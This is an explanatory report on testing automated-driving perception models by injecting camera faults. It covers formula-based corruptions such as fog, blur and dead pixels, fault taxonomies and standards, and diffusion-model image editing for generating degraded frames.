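# Testing driving perception with synthetic camera faults made by generative models

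## What is fault injection, and how do a car's cameras fail?

Fault injection means testing a system by deliberately introducing a fault and observing how the system responds. Engineers have done this since the 1970s, when the first experiments involved shorting connections on a circuit board and watching what the computer did. Later they corrupted memory, delayed network packets and altered source code. With automated vehicles, they also inject faults into camera images. A tester takes a picture from a car's front camera, adds a chosen fault (a smear of mud, a scatter of dead pixels, fog), feeds the altered picture to the driving software, and compares the output with the output for the clean picture.

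The software under test is usually a perception model, a neural network that turns camera images into lane positions, boxes around other vehicles or similar outputs. Testers have mostly added faults to the images with ordinary image processing, such as applying a blur filter or overlaying a photograph of scratched glass. Since about 2024, some of the faulty images have come from diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind most text-to-image generators, and testers have also begun using language models to write the fault descriptions. These tests find weaknesses cheaply. Whether they can also predict how reliable a vehicle will be on the road is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a camera fault and how often each kind occurs.

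### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in everyday English. The usual definitions come from ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) applies them to outward-facing sensors. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct value. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault.

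Suppose mud dries on a front camera's lens, covering the part of the picture where the right-hand lane marking usually appears. The mud is the fault. The lane software detects the edge of the mud as the marking and places the lane line half a metre too far to the left. That misplaced line is the error. The steering follows the line and the car drifts out of its lane, which is the failure.

A camera fault does not always make the car fail. Mud over a corner of the image that shows only sky may cause no error, and a line detected wrongly in a single frame may have no effect on steering when the controller averages over several frames. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) let a driving program steer a simulated car using only black images. Some of the runs on straight roads still succeeded, because the car rolled forward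 and nothing stood in its way. A tester who counted only crashes would have missed even this fault in those runs.

Whether a camera problem counts as a failure or a fault also depends on what is treated as the system. Ceccarelli and Secci, then researchers at the University of Florence, call these problems "failures", which is correct if the system is the camera, because it should deliver a clear picture and does not. For the driving software that receives it, the unclear picture is a fault at the input. The second usage is more convenient for testing the driving software.

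### The parts of a campaign

A campaign is a planned set of fault-injection runs. FARM, an older scheme from dependability engineering, divides a campaign into four parts: faults, activations, readouts and measures. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) adapts the scheme to neural networks that label pictures. The faults are the things to inject, the activations are the test inputs, the readouts are the recorded outputs, and the measures are the numbers computed from those outputs.

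The main experiment of Ceccarelli and Secci fits the scheme closely. Their fault list had 130 entries, including 25 strengths of blur, 10 levels of brightness and 36 images of dirt to lay over the scene. They used 480 street pictures from KITTI, a public collection recorded from a car driving around Karlsruhe. For the two programs that used a pair of cameras, they used 500. They applied every fault to every picture and kept one clean set as a baseline, so each single-camera program processed 131 versions of the 480 pictures, or 62,880 pictures. They stored the objects found in each picture in a text file and computed a score from these files.

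The clean baseline is easy to overlook, but the results mean little without it. It also gives some idea of how much the scores fluctuate. One program, FastBox, scored 86.63% on clean pictures and 87.25% on a set with dirt on the lens. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute such gains to fluctuation, and a loss of half a point may be fluctuation too. They single out one larger gain, in which a black line down the middle of one camera's picture raised another program's score for three-dimensional boxes from about 58% to 63%.

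Each entry in a fault list must specify which fault occurs, where, when, for how long and how severely. Combining the 130 entries two at a time would already give 8,385 pairs, even before varying when each fault begins. Someone therefore has to choose which faults to include, and a campaign's overall score depends on that choice.

Two tasks are common in this field. The first is lane following, in which the model estimates the lane centre or a steering command from the image to keep the vehicle in its lane. This is a regression problem, meaning that the output is one or more numbers on a continuous scale. The driving program in Ceccarelli and Secci's simulator did a similar task. It predicted five points along the path ahead from the current speed and one frame of 384 by 160 pixels, and a controller used those points to set the steering, throttle and brake. Other models output the steering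 angle directly. In either case the error has a size and a direction, and a tester can measure how far the output is from the correct answer, or how far it moves when the fault appears.

In object detection the output is a list of rectangles, each with a class such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. Here a fault can delete a box, invent one, shift it or give it the wrong class. KITTI's rule for cars accepts a box only if it overlaps the hand-drawn one by at least 70%. Two quantities follow: precision, the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. A detector that reports only what it is sure of has high precision and low recall, and loosening its threshold trades one for the other. Average precision (AP) compresses the whole trade-off into one figure. KITTI computes it at 40 evenly spaced levels of recall:

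$$AP = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{k=1}^{40} \max_{r \ge k/40} p(r)$$

where *p(r)* is the precision at recall *r*. A perfect detector scores 100%. The figure is handy for comparing 131 sets of pictures, but it does not distinguish a missed car fifty metres off from a missed car directly ahead.

### From the lens to the data link

The lens focuses the light entering the camera, so any flaw in or on the glass affects every later stage. Dirt is the typical lens fault, and others include scratches, raindrops, condensation and flare. With dirt, each detector's average score over the 36 overlays was within three points of its clean result. The effect of rain varied far more, depending on the size and number of drops. ResNet50, a single-camera detector, scored 87% with the mildest rain overlay and 21% with the worst.

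The light-sensitive cells of the image sensor behind the lens register only brightness, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of tiny colour filters. This mosaic, called the Bayer filter, repeats a square of two green cells, one red and one blue. If the filter fails, the colours come out wrong. Ceccarelli and Secci imitated this by turning the pictures grey. The scores of the four single-camera detectors dropped below 10%, although a person can easily find the cars in a black-and-white photograph. None of the detectors had been trained on altered colours, which probably explains much of the drop.

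The image sensor converts the light at each cell into an electrical charge and then into a number. A dead pixel is a cell that no longer responds and shows up as a fixed dot. Even 500 dead pixels lowered the worst-affected detector's score by only four points.

A dedicated processor, the image signal processor, turns the sensor's raw numbers into a picture. It fills in the two missing colours at every cell (demosaicing), removes noise, sharpens edges, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result. It also removes the coloured fringes that arise because glass bends different wavelengths by different amounts. When Ceccarelli and Secci left fringes in, FastBox's score fell from 87% to 23% at the milder of two levels, and below 1% at the stronger level with added blur. Demosaicing faults appeared to be even worse, with several detectors scoring exactly zero, but that result deserves less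 weight. The simulated fault doubled the picture's dimensions, and some detectors could not process a picture that large, so their zeros reflect its size more than the fault.

The last part of the camera system is the data link, the connection and driver software that carry finished frames to the driving computer. Possenti and colleagues describe frames whose lower half never arrives, lost packets, frames out of order and frames that freeze. A frozen frame is hard to detect because nothing in its pixels is wrong, but it shows the road from an earlier position. At ten frames a second, a frame that arrives eight frames late shows the road as it was 0.8 seconds earlier, and at 100 km/h the car has travelled 22 metres since then. Only the timestamps and the sequence of frames reveal such a fault.

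Some faults, such as water in the housing or a dead signal processor, leave no picture at all, which a vehicle can detect relatively easily. Faults that alter the picture are more troublesome because the software keeps using it.

### Where camera faults come from

Secci and Ceccarelli published the first version of their failure analysis at a software-reliability conference in 2020, and much of the later work on camera faults builds on it. They used failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established method in reliability engineering. The analyst lists how each component of a device can fail, traces the causes and effects, ranks the failures by risk, which combines probability and severity, and then proposes remedies. The expanded paper by Ceccarelli and Secci lists 26 failures, from banding to wind damage, and the component in which each arises. It does not rank them by risk because they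 found no reference data to support credible ratings. Instead, they measured the failures' effects on driving software. Such experiments can help estimate how severe a failure is but not how probable it is, however many test images are used.

Possenti and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, took up this analysis and widened it to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and to radar. They sort faults by origin and have also released a software toolkit that imitates them. For cameras, the five origins look like this:

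| Origin | Examples in a camera | Standard that mainly applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels, broken colour filter | ISO 26262 |
| Environmental | Fog, low sun, raindrops, mud on the protective window | ISO 21448 |
| Calibration | Drifting focal length, wrong white balance, a camera knocked out of alignment | ISO 26262 |
| Software | Failed demosaicing, lost or misordered frames | ISO 26262 |
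| Synergistic | A cracked lens that lets moisture in | Both |

In this taxonomy, "software" means the sensor's own embedded software. The taxonomy excludes mistakes by the perception model, such as missing a cyclist in a clean image. The synergistic entries are more conjectural than the rest because Possenti and colleagues derived them by combining single faults from the other four groups.

Faults with different origins can look alike. Mud on the window and dust on the sensor both leave dark patches, and Ceccarelli and Secci used one set of overlays for both. Blur may come from a failed vibration-reduction mechanism (hardware) or from a focal length that has drifted (calibration). An image-based test injects the symptom, so a single blurred picture can represent several causes. But the causes differ in how often they arise and how long they last. For example, a raindrop moves or dries, while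 a cracked lens stays cracked until someone replaces it.

### A broken sensor and a foggy road

The right-hand column of the table reflects the different scopes of two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, on the premise that the vehicle would be safe if every part worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken, and excludes the faults that fall under ISO 26262.

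A camera in fog shows why engineers wanted the second standard. The sensor and signal processor work correctly and accurately record a grey blur, but this type of camera cannot see far enough in such weather. ISO (2022) calls this kind of limit a "performance insufficiency". It calls the specific circumstance that activates the limit and so contributes to hazardous behaviour, in this case fog, a "triggering condition". The standard gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway, even though every component is working.

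As a rule of thumb, a problem belongs under ISO 26262 if replacing the camera with a new one of the same model would fix it, and under ISO 21448 if it wouldn't. Dead pixels therefore fall under the first standard and fog under the second. Mud is harder to classify, because a new camera would be clean but nobody would call the old one defective. Possenti and colleagues class mud as an environmental fault. They describe their whole mapping as indicative, noting that a camera that drifts out of calibration with age could fall under either standard. ISO itself lists weather under both standards and acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults.

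The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. An engineer can add diagnostics or a second camera to deal with a broken sensor. The options for fog include a different kind of sensor or a narrower operational design domain, the set of conditions (road type, weather, speed) in which the driving system is meant to work. The distinction matters less for testing, because the perception model receives pixels in either case. Engineers also use injection under ISO 26262 to check that safety mechanisms catch the faults they should, and ISO 21448 lists injecting potential triggering conditions among its verification measures. Possenti and colleagues follow common practice in the perception literature and use "fault" for both the broken sensor and the fog. The rest of this report uses the word in the same broad sense.

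### Why testers make the faults themselves

Recordings of real camera faults are scarce. Possenti and colleagues point out that public driving datasets with difficult conditions contain mostly bad weather and very little hardware damage, miscalibration or faulty embedded software. A developer might wait years for ordinary driving to produce a cracked lens at dusk with a cyclist alongside, and somebody would then have to find the episode in the recordings and label it.

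Staging such faults on a real road is dangerous because the car could hit someone. Ceccarelli and Secci used a simulator, where they completed 2,700 runs, roughly 80 hours of simulated driving, through a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The car was blind in some of those runs, and they stopped a run whenever it hit something.

Injecting faults also makes tests repeatable. To attribute a change in the output to the fault, a tester needs the same scene with and without it. Real mud never lands in the same pattern twice, and the traffic changes while someone wipes the lens. Ceccarelli and Secci could damage the same 480 photographs 130 times, and in the simulator they fixed the random seed so that every vehicle and pedestrian started each run from the same spot.

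The tester loses the link to physical quantities, so somebody has to decide how much blur counts as severe, usually by eye or by turning up a parameter. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated their severity levels against measurements of degraded cameras, and they ask readers to treat results based on those levels as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

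## How are camera faults imitated with ordinary image processing?

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, or three grids (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. A tester can therefore imitate many camera faults by applying a short formula to every pixel. In the formulas below, *J* is the clean picture, *I* is the faulty one, *x* is the position of a pixel, and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

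### Noise, blur and dead pixels

Noise is the grain that appears in photographs of dark scenes. To imitate it, the tester adds a random number to every pixel:

$$I(x) = \mathrm{clip}\big(J(x) + n(x)\big), \qquad n(x) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The numbers *n* come from a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise. "Clip" means results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. With σ at 0.08, about two-thirds of the pixel values change by less than 8% of the full range.

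Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, an operation called convolution:

$$I(x) = (J * K)(x) = \sum_{u} K(u)\,J(x-u)$$

The kernel *K* is a small grid of weights that add up to 1, and *u* runs over its cells. Equal weights in a disc imitate a lens that is out of focus, and equal weights along a line imitate movement during the exposure. The motion blur in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a horizontal line of 15 to 34 pixels, which smears the whole picture sideways by the same amount. But a camera on a car mostly moves forward, which stretches the picture outwards from the point ahead and smears nearby objects more than distant ones. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) therefore uses the distance to each point of the scene and treats sideways and forward movement separately.

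For dead pixels, the tester multiplies the picture by a mask *M*, which is 0 at the dead cells and 1 everywhere else:

$$I(x) = M(x)\,J(x)$$

Real pixel defects behave differently from black dots added to a finished picture. In *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025) model faults for a spacecraft navigating around a comet, drawing on earlier studies of commercial cameras. Those studies found that completely dead pixels are much rarer than "hot" ones, which still respond to light but add a false signal. This signal grows with the exposure time and the camera's sensitivity setting, so the same defect is more visible at night than at noon. Defects also occur close together more often than chance predicts, and demosaicing spreads each one to neighbouring pixels.

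### Fog at two distances

Fog dims the light from an object on its way to the camera and adds scattered daylight of its own. Both effects grow with distance. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) applied the standard optical model to street pictures, and most later work uses the same formula:

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here *d* is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, *t* is the share of its light that gets through, *A* is the brightness of the fog, and β is the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which *t* has fallen to 0.05, which is about 3/β. A β of 0.02 per metre therefore means a visibility of about 150 metres.

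Take a pixel on a dark car with a clean brightness of 0.2, in fog of that thickness. For *A*, 0.8 is a reasonable value: Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog and settled on a range from 0.64 to 0.86. If the car is 20 metres away, *t* is 0.670. At 100 metres it is 0.135. The pixel becomes

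$$I_{20} = 0.2 \times 0.670 + 0.8 \times 0.330 = 0.398$$

$$I_{100} = 0.2 \times 0.135 + 0.8 \times 0.865 = 0.719$$

The near car turns from dark to mid-grey, and the far one almost disappears into the fog. Fog multiplies the contrast between objects at the same distance by *t*. A white van with a brightness of 0.9 differs from the dark car by 0.7 in clear air, but by only 0.09 when both are 100 metres away in fog.

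Some test sets add fog without accounting for distance. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* lays a random cloud pattern over the picture at an opacity between 0.4 and 0.8. With an opacity of 0.6 and a cloud brightness of 0.8, the dark pixel becomes 0.56 at either distance. The near car therefore gets too much fog and the far car too little, though a detector is more likely to miss the far car in real fog.

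The full formula needs a distance for every pixel, which a photograph does not contain. Mohamed and Huang estimate it with Depth Pro, a neural network that predicts distance from a single picture. They also tried filling the gaps between lidar measurements, which was more accurate within lidar range, with 97% of pixels within a quarter of the true distance against 81% for Depth Pro. But this method placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which would leave a clear sky above a foggy street. Distance errors matter because distance is in the formula's exponent. For an object at 100 metres, an error of up to a quarter in either direction can put *t* anywhere between 0.08 and 0.22. *SynFog* (2024) also describes holes and sudden jumps in synthetic fog where the distance map is wrong.

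In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog to that of an older method 93% of the time. This is evidence that it looks more like fog to people, but it may not affect a detector the way real fog would.

Fog also raises a problem with label preservation, testers' term for the requirement that the correct answer for the clean image still holds for the degraded one. Mohamed and Huang keep the original boxes around vehicles, which are still in the right place because nothing in the picture has moved. But their thickest fog has a visibility of 50 metres, so at 100 metres *t* is 0.0025, and a car at that distance changes the pixel by less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A detector that reports nothing there is penalised for missing a car that no detector could find from the picture.

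### Five levels of severity

The practice of grading such faults in numbered steps owes much to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday things. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital defects such as heavy JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of every picture. They asked researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the test would then overstate how well a network copes with damage it wasn't trained on.

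Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For a corruption *c* with error rate *E* at severity *s*:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, averaged 76.7% over the 15 corruptions. Most of this improvement over AlexNet came from making fewer mistakes on clean pictures rather than from greater robustness. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions added, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

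The severity levels correspond only loosely to anything measurable. The software package yamle includes an adapted copy of the code with its settings. For ordinary photographs, the five noise levels have a σ of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. For pictures 32 pixels wide, they range only from 0.04 to 0.10, so level 5 on a small picture is milder than level 2 on a large one. The fog is a random cloud pattern that ignores how far away objects are, and between levels 3 and 4 its texture gets rougher but its strength stays the same. An extra corruption called "spatter" imitates splashes on the lens, with water at the first three levels and mud at the last two.

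The defocus levels use a disc with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels. Ten pixels are 4.5% of the width of a 224-pixel-wide picture, a common size for ImageNet tests, but only 0.4% of the width of a picture from a 2,448-pixel-wide car camera, so "level 5 blur" is a much milder test on the car camera's picture.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world. Their score, however, gives every corruption and severity level equal weight, even though drivers encounter frost less often than changes in daylight. The score is useful for ranking networks on a fixed test, but it does not estimate how often a network will be wrong outdoors.

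Severity can sometimes be set in physical units. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test framework for software that maps its surroundings and locates the camera within them, computes motion blur from the speed in kilometres per hour and the exposure time in milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h moves 28 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure, and an engineer can check the speed and exposure time against a real vehicle. The calculation assumes that the camera moves straight ahead through a static scene. The framework sets rain in millimetres per hour, from 3 to 200, but sets dirt as a number of particles, from 15 to 150, because no comparable unit for dirt is in common use.

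### A toolkit for sequences of faults

The common corruptions treat each picture separately, but a car's camera delivers a stream of pictures. The software toolkit of Possenti and colleagues works on streams. It has 94 fault routines, 41 for cameras and the rest for lidar and radar. The camera routines cover 15 hardware faults, 13 environmental, 4 calibration, 6 software and 3 synergistic. Most have four severity levels, from mild to extreme, but faults that are either present or absent, such as a crashed driver program, have none.

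The toolkit injects faults in bursts, meaning unbroken runs of faulty frames. The tester can write out each burst in a plan file, or give the program a number of bursts, a range of lengths and a target share of faulty frames and let it draw up the plan. Within a burst, a crack in the lens keeps the same shape from frame to frame, while a passing disturbance gets a new random pattern each time. A few faults need earlier frames. "Ghosting", for example, blends the current frame with an old one:

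$$\tilde{I}_t = (1-\alpha)\,I_t + \alpha\,I_{t-d}$$

At the mild level, the old frame is one frame behind the current one and contributes 10% of the brightness (α = 0.10). At the extreme level, it is eight frames behind and contributes half of it, so every moving car appears twice.

For each frame, the toolkit records the fault, its category and severity, the affected part of the camera, the burst and the random seed. A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. The same seed always produces the same choices, so anyone with the clean recording and the seeds can rebuild every damaged frame exactly. Testers can also check fault-detection software against the record. It gives the frame in which each fault began, so they can count how many frames pass before the software raises an alarm.

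Repeating a fault exactly matters most when something else changes between tests. Suppose a lane model fails on a muddy picture, the developers retrain it, and it then passes on a new muddy picture. The retraining may have worked, or the second smear may have missed the lane marking. Testers can tell which only by using the same smear on the same frame. According to a copy of their instructions at ecosyste.ms, Hendrycks and Dietterich prefer testers to use their saved picture files instead of recomputing the corruptions, so that everyone tests on the same pixels.

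The effect of a random patch depends on where it lands, so a tester who wants typical behaviour needs many seeds, fixed in advance. For three of their lidar pictures, Possenti and colleagues tried 100 seeds and chose the one that hid the most distant points. They did so openly, to make the effect visible on the page, but a test campaign that picked its seeds this way would measure something close to the worst case.

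Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that their routines copy the visible symptoms of a fault without simulating the physics behind it. They leave calibration of the severity levels and comparison with real rain and snow recordings to future work. The paper's examples are illustrations on one frame per type of sensor, and the paper reports no measurements on a perception model. The toolkit draws dead pixels in small clusters so that they remain visible in large pictures, although real ones are usually isolated. Each frame can have only one fault, so the only combinations available are those built into the three synergistic routines, such as a broken lens with condensation.

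The camera routines also work on finished pictures, after the image signal processor has run. This makes the toolkit usable with almost any public dataset, since few contain raw sensor data. But in a real camera, the signal processor would sharpen, smooth and compress a sensor defect along with the rest of the picture, and a defect added afterwards doesn't go through these steps.

### Faults on the data link

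Some faults occur in the data link between the camera and the computer, where frames travel as packets, usually under a standard called MIPI CSI-2. The packets carry a checksum, a number that the receiver recomputes to check that the data arrived intact. Other signals mark the end of each line and each frame. If a loose cable corrupts a packet, the computer has to detect the error and then choose whether to discard the frame, repair it or raise an alarm. A tester cannot check any of this by editing image files, because the files reach the perception model without transmission errors.

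General Motors has built a programmable chip that plugs into the car's computer in place of a camera and behaves like one (Rai, 2026, *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles*). The chip generates video, wraps it in standard packets and alters chosen packets just before sending them. It makes each change in the same clock cycle as it sends the byte, so the fault adds no delay that might disturb the test. The car's computer triggers the faults by command, and engineers can repeat a test down to the frame number.

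GM's fault list includes frozen frames and missing lines, whose appearance can be imitated in image files. It also includes wrong checksums, damaged packet headers, missing end-of-frame markers and short circuits in the cable, which exist only on the link. Rai notes that most real cameras cannot produce such faults on request, so engineers used to wait for them to occur or disturb the cables by hand.

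The two methods test different things. Rai says the chip sends generated test patterns, not street scenes, so the platform can show whether the computer detects a broken stream, but not where a lane model would steer if the computer missed it. Rai also says that faults which once took repeated vehicle tests to recreate now take seconds, but gives no figures for the time saved or the defects found.

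### Where the formulas work and where they fail

Hand-written operations have three advantages that any replacement has to match. First, the tester knows what caused a change in the output. Second, the tester can set the severity of the fault exactly. For example, doubling β halves the visibility in any scene. Third, the geometry usually doesn't change, so a lane marking occupies the same pixels before and after. Faults such as a tilted camera or a distorted lens do move the road within the frame, but the tester can move the labels with the same formula.

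The formulas do worst when a fault's appearance depends on what is in front of the camera. Dirt is a good example, and papers imitate it in different ways. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) divides the picture into a ten-by-ten grid and scatters faint patches in each cell, making them stronger over bright areas because dirt shows up more there. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* draws dark, soft-edged spots. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* blurs the picture inside two to four ellipses. All of these are reasonable guesses, but a model's score on one kind of "dirt" is a poor predictor of its score on another.

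Raindrops are even harder to imitate because each one acts as a small lens on the glass, showing a bent, shrunken view of the street that changes with every scene. Drops also move, so *PerturbationDrive* (2026) tracks each one from frame to frame.

Glare has to come from a light source, but the simplest formula adds a bright spot at a random position, which may be on a tree trunk or the side of a lorry. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) improves on this by adding halos and streaks that extend from regions that are already bright. However, a white van and the sun can both have the maximum brightness of 1 in a photograph, so this method can still add glare to the van, even though only the sun would dazzle a camera.

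When a tester combines faults, the order of applying them matters. To imitate mud on the lens on a foggy day, the tester should add the fog first and the mud second, so that mud with a brightness of 0.1 stays at 0.1. In the opposite order, the fog formula treats the mud as part of the scene. If the road behind it is 100 metres away, the mud brightens to 0.71 and nearly vanishes. The right order avoids this mistake, but other interactions have no simple formula. Rain washes mud off, wet asphalt reflects headlights, and real fog softens the light on everything. Fog added to a photograph from a sunny day leaves hard shadows under the nearby cars, and no value of β turns them into the shadows of an overcast day.

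## How does an image-generating model degrade a camera frame?

An image generator can change the parts of a scene that the fog formula leaves unchanged. Training on huge numbers of photographs lets it redraw a whole street as it might look in fog, with soft shadows and a pale sky, but it may also make unwanted changes to the road.

Most newer generators are diffusion models, and many work on a compressed version of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which the free image generator Stable Diffusion uses.

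### Compressing the frame

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images. To train one, developers add random noise to a picture and adjust the network until it can estimate the noise they added. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and have the network remove it a little at a time. This is slow on full-size pictures, so Rombach and colleagues first compress the picture with another network, the encoder, and add and remove noise only in the compressed version, called the latent. A decoder network then turns the finished latent back into pixels.

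"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" compares compression factors from 1 to 32 and reports the best balance between 4 and 16. Training was slow with smaller factors, and a factor of 32 removed too much detail. Stable Diffusion uses a factor of 8, so each cell of the latent covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and a frame of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a latent of 28 by 28 cells. Each pixel holds three numbers and each cell holds four, so the frame shrinks from 150,528 numbers to 3,136.

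The decoded picture looks like the original, but its pixels differ slightly even without added noise. Rombach and colleagues caution that this can limit performance on tasks that need fine pixel-level accuracy. A tester can measure the effect by encoding and decoding clean frames and running the driving model on the results. Any shift in the lane estimate then comes from the compression rather than the simulated fault.

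### Adding noise and removing it

To edit a picture instead of inventing one, a program starts the denoising partway through. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, developed this method to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic photographs. In a latent diffusion model, the program first mixes the clean latent *z*₀ with random noise ε:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

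In the usual version, α² + σ² = 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number *t* rises. The tester controls how much noise is added by setting the denoising strength, a number between 0 and 1. According to Hugging Face's *Image-to-image*, the documentation of a widely used software library, the strength also determines how many denoising steps the program runs. MindSpore Lab, which maintains a version of that library, gives an example with 50 steps and a strength of 0.8, in which the program adds 40 steps of noise and then denoises for 40 steps. At a strength of 0.3, it would denoise for 15 steps.

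In Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, a strength of 0.3 makes α about 0.8 and σ about 0.6, so the frame still outweighs the noise. At a strength of 0.8, the library's default, α is about 0.2 and σ is about 0.98.

The network then removes the noise under a text prompt, such as "dense fog on a road". A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which enter the denoising network at several of its layers. At each step the program computes two noise estimates, one with the prompt *c* and one with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference between them:

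$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced this technique. With a guidance scale *s* of 1, the program uses only the estimate made with the prompt. Hugging Face uses a default of 7.5. At that scale, if the estimate for one number in the latent is 0.50 without the prompt and 0.54 with it, the program uses 0.50 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.80. Some papers, including *DiffuVST* (2023), write the formula with a weight *w* equal to *s* − 1, so a *w* of 6.5 is the same setting as an *s* of 7.5.

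Even mild guidance makes a large difference. When Rombach and colleagues set the guidance scale to 1.5, their text-to-image model improved from 23.3 to 12.6 on FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains that larger scales make pictures follow the prompt more closely but also make them less varied. A tester who generates a hundred fog pictures at a high scale may therefore get much the same fog in all of them.

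After the last step, the decoder produces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and the tester gives it to the lane model.

### Too little noise or too much

Meng and colleagues found that more noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the input. For their coloured strokes, starting points between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well. That range may not suit camera faults, because the model has to add a visible fault without moving the road.

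At a strength of 0.3, the noise hides fine texture but averages out over large areas. The blue sky and dark distant trees remain visible, so the network tends to restore a clear day. Fog would have to lighten both, but the result may be only a faint haze. A tester who assumes the image matches the prompt will then conclude that the lane model copes well with fog.

At a strength of 0.8, the noise is nearly five times as strong as what remains of the frame. Narrow details are hard to recover, such as a lane marking six pixels wide, which is narrower than a single latent cell. The network may then draw a marking wherever one would look natural. If it draws the marking one cell to the left, the marking moves eight pixels, or 3.6% of the frame's width, but the label still gives the old position. A lane model that correctly follows the new marking then gets a worse score. Hugging Face notes that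 at a strength of 1, the program essentially ignores the input picture.

There may be a usable range in between, but it depends on the fault. Changing the colour of the light takes less noise than covering a verge with snow, and for some faults every setting that produces the fault may also move the lane. Meng and colleagues suggest a binary search, in which a user looks at a trial picture and decides whether the next one should be more realistic or more faithful. They found that one value worked for all reasonable inputs in the same task, so a tester could do this search once for each fault. *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (Pasandideh and Rettberg, 2026) instead takes the strength for each scenario from a language model's output.

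The strength setting is a poor measure of a fault's severity. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 may thicken the fog, but it can also alter the trees, the road surface and the cars, whereas doubling β in the fog formula only halves the visibility. Changing the random seed also changes the fog, even at the same strength. If a lane model's error rises with the strength, the tester cannot tell from that alone whether thicker fog or another change in the image caused it.

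### Ways to hold the road in place

Several other methods give the network more information about the original frame or restrict which parts it can change.

Instruction editing takes a complete picture and a command such as "add heavy rain". InstructPix2Pix, a common choice, feeds the original picture's latent into the network at every step, alongside the noisy one, so the layout remains available even when denoising starts from pure noise. The tester sets two guidance scales, one for the text and one for the image. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three diffusion methods for testing lane-keeping software and shows that too high a text scale can damage the road. Too high an image scale can leave out the requested change. The method favors preserving the scene but doesn't guarantee that any pixel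 stays the same.

The robustness-testing toolkit NRTK offers InstructPix2Pix with default scales of 8 for the text and 2 for the image. NRTK's *Apply Generative Perturbations* calls the feature experimental and warns that it does not guarantee correct bounding boxes. The toolkit also shrinks the picture before editing it. NRTK's example goes from 960 by 540 pixels to 456 by 256, which would reduce a distant car from 20 pixels wide to fewer than 10. A fair baseline is therefore the clean picture shrunk to the same size.

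Inpainting regenerates only the part of the picture outside a protective mask. Baresi and colleagues use a mask from their simulator to protect the road, so the lane markings stay in place while the generator replaces everything else. This is a good way to test whether a lane model depends on the scenery, but it is less suitable for camera faults because a fault such as fog would appear everywhere except on the road.

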